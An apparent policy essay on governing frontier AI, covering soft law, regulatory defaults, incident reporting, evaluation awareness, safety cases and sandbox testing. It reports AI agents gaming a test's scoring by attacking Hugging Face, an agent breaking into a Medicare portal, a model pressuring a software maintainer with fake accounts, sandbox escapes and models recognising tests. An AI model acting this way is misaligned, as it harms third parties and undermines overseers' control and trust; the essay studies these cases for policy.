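Industry would probably provide most of the money, because good testing needs expensive computers and people whom AI companies also want to hire. The board would include independent experts. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body working "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described the proposal as one of several ideas under discussion.

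Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a government agency closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the day it started. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would not have to submit models until someone had decided that the tests worked. That plan would be easier to start, but a developer with a worrying model could choose not to submit it while the tests were unproven.

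Other critics doubt that FINRA itself works well. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with SEC oversight. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks self-regulation can be a small part of a larger regulatory system but can't replace it.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, are more sympathetic to the idea and more specific about what could go wrong. They compare industry funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's board has more public than industry members, but the public members' interests can shift over time. An AI body would also need guaranteed access to models, including those that companies use only internally, and its findings would make it a target for spies. The three,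 who include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, would separate funding from decisions. Only neutral sources would pay for defining "safe", companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. Certification would cover a developer's continuing procedures, since a certificate for one version of a model is little evidence about the next.

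### Soft law after five years

Soft law means standards, codes and commitments that guide conduct but that courts cannot directly enforce. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) argues for using it to govern AI. People can write soft law quickly, drop it if it fails and apply it across borders. Statutes can take too long to arrive. Fifteen years earlier, Marchant had heard people insist that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, but in 2021 the United States still had no statute specific to nanotechnology.

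Marchant thought that promises need enforcement. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez had collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that commitments were kept. The better ones had some indirect means of enforcement. Leading journals, for example, won't publish stem cell research unless the scientists followed agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore a code, and courts may treat an established code as the measure of reasonable care.

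Kornbluh replied in November 2026 that the experiment was over and self-regulation had failed. AI companies had made a series of promises, from those at the 2024 Seoul summit to a "morally binding" White House accord in September 2026. But she cited a biosecurity expert whose chatbot described how to release a superbug, and a security firm whose AI agents got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours.

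Not all of these examples show a company breaking a promise, and they offer little evidence about codes that outsiders enforce, such as the European code of practice, which is backed by a statute and fines. But Marchant's best example is hard to reproduce in AI, because a company can sell a model without anyone's approval, whereas a stem cell researcher needs journals. He foresaw this difficulty, writing that companies are harder to persuade when a guideline would cost them profits. For frontier AI, Kornbluh has the better argument about voluntary commitments alone. Soft law still seems useful for working out detail quickly, as long as somebody with legal power can act when a company ignores it.

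### When nobody acts

When an agency misses a deadline, usually nothing happens, and companies that dislike a rule gain from each month of delay. Kornbluh wants default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline, as in American hazardous waste law.

In 1984 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for a long list of hazardous wastes by fixed dates, the last in May 1990. If the agency had set no standard for a waste by then, companies could no longer dispose of that waste on land. Most companies would have found this worse than any standard the agency was likely to write, so they had a reason to want the agency to finish, and it met the final deadline.

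Congress could attach a similar default to Kelly's hazard levels. If the agencies hadn't published the levels after six months, developers might have to keep new frontier models off the market until the levels came out. The FRONTIER Act has a milder default, which would require large developers to publish a safety framework a year after the bill became law. The bill itself lists what the framework must cover, so developers would have duties even if an agency were late.

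The Commission's November 2025 proposal had the opposite default. It linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. Companies help write those standards, so some of those who would have to comply could have gained time by working slowly. The final regulation has fixed dates, which removes that incentive unless companies expect another postponement.

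Harsh defaults have drawbacks. An agency may publish poor rules just to stop the default from taking effect. Legislators also have to choose the default when they know least about the technology, and they may suspend it as its start date approaches.

A sunset clause also sets a default, because the law ends if the legislature does nothing. It forces legislators to reconsider a rule that may have become useless, but it helps those who prefer no rule. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 after ten years because Congress didn't renew it, and the ban's opponents only had to prevent a vote. A review clause, which requires officials to re-examine a law while it stays in force, is safer when a gap in protection could do lasting damage. The Commission's power over the compute threshold combines the two, since legislators can end that power every five years but it continues if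 they do nothing.

### The objection to delegation

Delegation takes decisions away from elected officials, and some of those decisions aren't technical. The FRONTIER Act would treat a model's remaining risk as acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but had a one in a thousand chance of causing a million deaths. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, or about $13 billion at roughly the value US agencies place on a life, so the model would pass. Many voters would reject that bargain. Experts can estimate the probability, but they have no special authority to decide whether the country should accept the risk.

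American courts have also limited what agencies can do with broad wording. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of major economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. As Kornbluh points out, the Court has since let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, so an expert body can't count on lasting protection from politics.

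Private regulators face further limits. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A year later, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy because a federal agency kept control. An AI standards body could probably write tests and recommend that a release be blocked, but leaving the final decision to a government agency would be legally safer.

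Congress can still delegate a great deal if it says so plainly. It would be much easier to defend a statute that let an agency block a frontier model, named the dangers that justify blocking it and let the agency choose the tests than one that required "reasonable care" and left the agency to infer the rest. But the court decisions also push more of the important choices back to Congress, which is slower than any of the bodies it might delegate to. Kornbluh proposes putting specific duties, deadlines and defaults in the statute itself, so that judges and presidents have less room to weaken them. Legislators would then have to get more of the detail right at the start.

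## Learning about dangers soon enough to act

Courts, agencies and auditors can't respond to a danger until they learn about it, and most evidence about frontier AI first appears inside the companies that build it. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, calls the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Its latest edition (February 2026) explains that AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may impose useless rules that are hard to remove, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

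This resembles Collingridge's dilemma of control, but companies already have much of the missing evidence in their records or could produce it in a few weeks. A law can require them to look for it and hand it over.

### Evidence as a goal and as an excuse

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should be guided by evidence and should also help produce it faster. They propose that governments encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and legally protect independent researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Legislators can support all of these measures without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Three of the paper's authors also led the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, California's law on frontier developers.

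*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns about legislators who demand strong evidence before acting. Similar demands helped tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s delay regulation. The evidence about AI is also skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and pay for much of the research, and because familiar harms are easier to measure than unprecedented ones. A high standard of proof can therefore lead governments to neglect some risks even if everyone involved is honest. The paper lists 15 regulatory goals that would help people find and study risks, and it finds that all seven jurisdictions it examined, including the United States, China and the EU, still have much to do.

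In practice the two papers recommend similar laws. They disagree more about what to do in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues worry about policy based on hype, while Casper and colleagues worry about waiting for proof that companies have little reason to supply.

A rule that gathers evidence needs less evidence to justify it than a rule that restricts development. Suppose a danger would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution that costs 10 would fully prevent it. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of the danger is above 10%, so a government that puts the chance at 8% won't take it. Now suppose a reporting duty costs 1 and, if the danger is real, gives the government a 50% chance of finding out in time. The duty is worth 0.08 × 0.5 × (100 − 10) = 3.6, well above its cost. If the reports always arrive too late for the precaution to work, the duty is worth nothing, however accurate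 they are.

### Where the information comes from

Governments have five main ways to find out what is happening inside AI companies:

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | What a company plans to do about the dangers it has listed | Doesn't show whether the plan works |
| Incident report | What has gone wrong | Covers only what the company has noticed and the law defines as an incident |
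| Whistleblower | What staff know and the company hasn't disclosed | Someone has to risk a career |
| Government testing | What a model can do | Often voluntary, and usually shortly before release |
| Outside investigation | How and why something happened | The company may control access and publication |

SB 53 uses the first three. Since January 2026, developers have been required to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report.

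California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to undermine its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's amended law largely follows these definitions.

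SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The law doesn't extend this protection to employees who talk to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Government testing depends much more on companies' goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, but no law requires companies to submit them. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. Because AISI can lose access from one version to the next, it can't promise the government that it will see a dangerous model in time.

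### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them began communicating on July 8 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Some of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. On July 11 agents began attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. About 700 took part, and the attack wound down on July 12 after many of the runs ended.

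OpenAI didn't notice the attack for a week, according to people familiar with the investigation (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). By then the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI announced the attack on its website on a Wednesday, probably July 22 (SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* gives only the day of the week). On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber agency, issued a public notice about the incident (ASD, 2026).

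Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, arrived at OpenAI on July 29 for a planned two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time, so they spent six days there in total. METR published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report and 46 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some facts.

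METR's investigators had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from what they published. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI investigated the attack. METR therefore couldn't establish when the company noticed the attack, the most important fact for judging reporting deadlines. Unnamed sources gave journalists that information, and SB 53 wouldn't protect them for doing so.

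METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also acknowledges that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have had to consider whether developers would keep inviting outsiders.

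One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post of METR's findings on the forum LessWrong, wanted AI companies to grant the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. The board can compel people to provide evidence, and it usually publishes the basic facts within about a month, long before it determines the cause. If AI companies wouldn't agree to this voluntarily, the reader thought legislators should require it for incidents above a set severity. METR also favours investigating in stages, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, because tracing misbehaviour to its causes in training could take weeks or months, while a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

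### The breach of the Medicare portal

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

Someone at OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

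Nobody noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare portal, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after the email. The email had offered a briefing, but Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

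The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The company apologised for both the breach and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026).

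Australia's official review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks, for not helping them recognise a new kind of incident. On November 10 Albanese promised "mandatory" safeguards and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The recommendation the government accepted that day was more cautious: it should "consider" compulsory reporting within a fixed time. This creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

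### Which duty would have helped

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–12 | June 19 |
| OpenAI notices | About a week later | By August 12, up to 54 days later |
| Affected organisation learns | Apparently before OpenAI did | Email on September 10, read on September 11 |
| Public learns | Probably July 22 | By September 24 |
| Outside account | METR's report, August 26 | Recommendations of the government review, November 10 |
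| New legal duty | None yet | Legislation planned for 2027 |

The argument for governing without forecasts depends on warning signs appearing before any very serious harm, and in these cases they did. The Medicare breach came 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who could have acted on it didn't know it had happened, so it was useless as a warning until August.

Shorter reporting deadlines would have helped only a little. If California's 15-day deadline had run from August 12, a report would have been due on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI's email. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on August 15, 26 days before the email. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, about two-thirds of the delay, because both begin only once the developer knows about the incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI seems to have gone public within days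 of noticing, well within California's limit.

The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident anyway, because it injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The case for counting the Hugging Face attack is stronger, because METR found that agents had tried to mislead OpenAI's scoring system, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A report under either law would also have gone to state officials, and neither law requires them to inform Canberra.

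Europe's code of practice comes closer to covering such cases. It gives the companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. But the five days also start when the company becomes aware of the breach, and the report goes to regulators, not to the organisation that the model broke into.

Three other duties would have helped more in the Medicare case. Rules could require developers to review what their agents did on the open internet soon after each run, report any unauthorised access to someone else's system even if it caused little damage, and tell the system's owner directly. With seven days for the review and three for the notice, Services Australia would have known about the breach by June 29. OpenAI would then have had at least 12 days to tighten its tests before the attack on Hugging Face began, though it might have treated the breach as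 an isolated fault instead.

A duty to search for incidents matters because a reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a slight incentive not to look. A developer that never searches its old records discovers fewer incidents and has less to report. OpenAI did search its old records and drew heavy criticism for what it found.

Searching is difficult, though, because incidents are rare and even an accurate check can raise many false alarms. Suppose agents access something they shouldn't in one run out of every 10 million. A billion runs would contain 100 such incidents. If an automated check caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one harmless run in 10,000, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Developers can reduce the work by starting with agents that have internet access or few safeguards. The Medicare agent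 would have been among the first checked. A lower threshold for reporting creates a similar problem for governments, because someone has to read the reports and recognise the important ones, as the daily check of the Services Australia inbox shows.

AISI's own experience suggests that quick disclosure is possible. AISI (2026) found in July that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody suffered real harm. AISI published an incident report on August 4. It published a deeper analysis in October, on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 test runs. AISI published the basic facts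 without waiting for a full explanation, though the comparison with OpenAI isn't entirely fair, because AISI had far fewer runs to search and no product to protect.

Disclosures can also change how a developer rates its own models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It said recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

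### When a model recognises a test

Incident reports describe what has already happened, so governments rely on testing to find dangers sooner. A test of a model's behaviour is good evidence only if the model behaves roughly the same way outside the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested.

Models now often recognize that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test. Anthropic measured how often signs inside the model linked its recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.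 This second measure can be lower because a model can consider the possibility that it is in a test without changing what it does.

Cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often awareness affected the model's choices but not in which direction or by how much. Without that, readers can't tell how far to discount good results. Suppose a model would behave badly in 2% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 1,000 tests, testers should expect about 20 failures. If it recognised 96% of them, they should expect 0.8 failures and would have about a 45% chance of seeing none. If it recognised 43%, they should expect about 11. These are extreme assumptions, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. But the example shows that how much test awareness weakens the evidence depends on how much it changes behaviour, which neither percentage measures.

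If a model can recognise when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests becomes harder to interpret. Misbehaviour is still informative, and may be even more worrying if the model recognised the test. Recognition therefore weakens a rule that lets a company release a model after it passes a behavioural test more than it weakens a rule that requires stronger safeguards after a failure.

Companies could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, if they have enough records and users' privacy allows it. But monitoring models in use has its own problems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

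### Models outside public view

The Medicare agent was for internal use, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on several models, including an unreleased one that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". Rules that apply only after a model's release might not have covered either case. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it, and government testers usually see only the versions about to reach the public.

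SB 53 partly covers this period. Large developers must send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also discusses the company's unreleased models. But a quarterly summary would have been of little use in July, when the attack came three days after the agents' first messages. A company also can't report an incident it hasn't found. Regulators could ask for notice when a company first gives a new internal model access to the internet or to the company's important systems. The company always knows when it does that, so nobody would have to decide whether the model had crossed a capability threshold.

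### Harms with no small precursor

Even prompt reports and honest tests would give little warning of a harm that is severe the first time it occurs. A person who uses AI to make a biological weapon may succeed on the first serious attempt. Until then, the count of past incidents would have been zero, which would have reassured a developer with weak optimism.

Capabilities can appear abruptly too. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps in a row and a model must get every one right. At 90% reliability per step, it completes the attack about 0.5% of the time. At 98% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% about 61%. Someone who counted only completed attacks would see almost nothing and then a sudden jump, even if the model had improved steadily at each step. Tests of the separate steps can therefore give earlier warning than incident reports or tests of the whole attack, if the testers know what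 the steps are. Anthropic's August report lists, among the limits of its assessment, the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

Some harms may have no steps that anyone has thought to measure, because they come from many systems acting together. Each agent in the Hugging Face attack was working on its own task, and testing one agent alone wouldn't have shown what 700 would do once they could communicate. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one. If no similar incident comes to light over the next year, developers may have fixed the problem or become worse at noticing it. A regulator could tell which only by checking how well the monitoring works, for example by having developers plant harmless simulated incidents and counting how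 many their staff find.

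## Making AI trustworthy, secure and aligned without knowing what comes next

If a danger may arrive without warning, some protection has to be in place before anyone detects it. Some precautions can be taken early because they depend little on what the next model can do. A developer can guard a model's weights, and a hospital can keep offline backups, without knowing which model will make the precaution necessary. Trustworthiness, security and alignment each need their own measures, and a system can meet one of these aims and fail another, although governments often speak of them as a single quality.

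### Three aims that can come apart

A trustworthy system gives people good reason to rely on it. A hospital's triage tool is trustworthy if an independent laboratory has measured its error rate on similar patients and the doctors know which cases it handles badly. A secure system resists theft and tampering, so an instruction that a criminal hides in an email can't make an AI assistant forward its owner's files. An aligned system pursues what its developers and users intended. If a manager asks an aligned agent to cut the company's computing bill, it switches off idle servers but leaves the backups alone.

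Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's tests in July. Nobody had tampered with the model, so this was a failure of alignment, not security. If a thief copied the weights of a well-behaved model and retrained it, that would be a security failure. A model could also be aligned and secure without being trustworthy. If its developer lets nobody check it, outsiders have no better reason to rely on it than on a dangerous model.

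Alignment also depends on whose intentions count. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025), a security expert, imagines a chatbot that recommends an airline because the AI company gets a kickback. No one has hacked the chatbot and it works as its developer intended, but it works against the user's interests. Schneier calls such systems double agents. He distinguishes trust in a friend's character from trust in strangers, which rests on laws and technologies that make their behaviour predictable. A passenger can get into a stranger's car because the ride company tracks the journey and both sides leave ratings. Schneier expects people to treat conversational AI as a friend even though it is a company's service.

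People may therefore trust AI whether or not it is trustworthy, and a campaign to raise public trust could do harm if the systems haven't improved. Schneier wants laws on transparency and minimum security, with penalties large enough to change behaviour. He would place these duties on the companies and people who control AI, and thinks it is a mistake to try to regulate the AI itself.

### A safety case, from claim to evidence

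In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required the operator of each offshore installation to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The regulator has to be able to find flaws in the operator's argument, but it doesn't have to know in advance how the operator will achieve safety.

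Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 has much the same structure. In one part, Anthropic argues that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe because the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. If it is wrong about the last point, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are still "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

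Anthropic has four sources of evidence against severe hidden misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It treats each source as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the four are fairly independent. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a model has such a flaw, and each result is three times as likely if the model is sound. Four independent results reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If a shared weakness makes the four worth only one result, the chance is still 7.7%. A model's ability to recognise tests could be such a weakness, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its report.

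A safety case also applies only to the setting it describes. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview didn't have dangerous coherent goals, although the company had seen it take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Staff were already using the model heavily, and Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before expanding its internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use. The institute therefore wants less reliance on tests before deployment and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A regulator could apply this by treating a safety case as expired whenever the developer changes the model or gives it new permissions.

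Outsiders have little reason to trust an argument that only its author can check. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed whether the model could automate AI research, and thought it unlikely that it could do so fully. METR took no payment, but it had only ordinary access to the model and relied on Anthropic for some information. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Other outsiders work only from documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, compares how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's reports on their models are, without testing the models.

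Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data about its risk thresholds and then bases the final decision on "vibes". Mowshowitz still thinks most of the decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. A safety case would still involve this kind of judgment, but it can show critics which step of the argument depends on it.

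### Guarding weights, limiting permissions and testing shutdown

Developers protect a model's weights by encrypting them, limiting who can reach them and requiring two people to approve access. They can also cap outgoing traffic from the servers, which slows theft because the files are so large. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy that in about six hours. With a cap of one megabyte per second, the theft would take 32 days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. The cap works however capable the model is, but it doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a drive or a rival from training a new model on the old one's answers.

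An agent with limited permissions gets only the files, tools and network access its task requires. Developers often enforce these limits with a sandbox, an isolated environment on a computer. The limits reduce the damage an agent can do if it is misaligned or a criminal has hijacked it, and the developer doesn't have to know which has happened.

But staff can be wrong about the limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left an evaluation partner's environment open to the internet. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 records, but that search missed some tests, including the January test in which the fourth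 occurred. It then scanned 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. An automatic attempt to reach an outside address before each test might have revealed the error with far less work.

A shutdown mechanism needs similar checks. In a useful drill, staff stop every copy of an agent, cancel its passwords, confirm that no scheduled job restarts it, and time the whole process. They also need to know how a shutdown would affect the people who rely on the agent, because a hospital that can't book patients without it will hesitate to switch it off.

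Even a perfect off switch wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI noticed it only about a week after it began. An agent that takes one action per second takes more than 600,000 in a week. If detection takes a week, cutting the shutdown time from ten minutes to one makes almost no difference.

### Knowing a standard and following it

Several developers publish standards for how their models should behave. Anthropic's, called Claude's Constitution, includes an instruction to behave consistently "whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema). A standard like this doesn't mention any particular ability, so a developer can apply it to a later model without rewriting it. Developers train a model towards the standard by showing it examples of good conduct and by rewarding it when its attempts at tasks comply.

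A model can identify an action as harmful when asked and still take it. In the AISI tests, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic notes that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked people in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets must be part of the simulation. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models produced similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nobody involved is real.

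Anthropic has since measured a related behaviour, sandbox escape. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes and put something useful outside, such as a password. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, written for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency or tell the model to search for something, but they never give it permission to leave. A stronger sandbox surrounds each weak one to prevent real harm.

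*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched five months earlier. The rates vary widely depending on which behavior is counted. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they used what they found without a reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

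Anthropic warns that these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers chose tempting situations and turned off the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products, so the rate per ordinary task should be much lower. But agents may carry out a great many ordinary tasks. Suppose they complete 100 million a month and one in 10,000 offers a similar opening. They would misuse 310 openings a month at a rate of 3.1%, and 3,900 at 39%. The number of openings may also rise, because more capable models find flaws that earlier ones missed. During outside testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox vulnerability to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, though the company rated the incident low severity.

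Anthropic suspects that training on examples of respecting boundaries helped the newer models do better, but it isn't sure. If the models learned to respect boundaries in general, the improvement should carry over to new situations. It may not carry over if they learned only to respect sandboxes that resemble Anthropic's, or to behave well when they recognise a test.

Some of the remedies are simple. When developers described the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions, and told it to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to get out fell by 68% to 96%. The researchers also gave models a tool for reporting security flaws and added an automatic check of each command before it ran. With all three measures, unjustified use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Zero failures in 1,700 trials is still consistent with a true rate of almost 0.2%, at the usual 95%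 confidence level. The results are good evidence that developers can greatly reduce a bad behaviour once they have measured it, but much weaker evidence about behaviours that nobody has thought to test.

### Checking work that the checker couldn't do

Training a model to meet a standard requires someone to judge whether it did. This is harder when the model's output draws on knowledge the judge lacks. If the judge misses a subtle flaw and rewards the output, training makes such flaws more common.

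In some fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, the program Lean could verify OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication but could never have discovered the proof. Lean can check a proof because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a valid step. No program can check in the same way whether a model's advice on a merger is honest.

Researchers have also tried to help weaker judges through debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories the judges hadn't read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. However, these judges lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting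 the story. A judge who can't follow the arguments may benefit much less.

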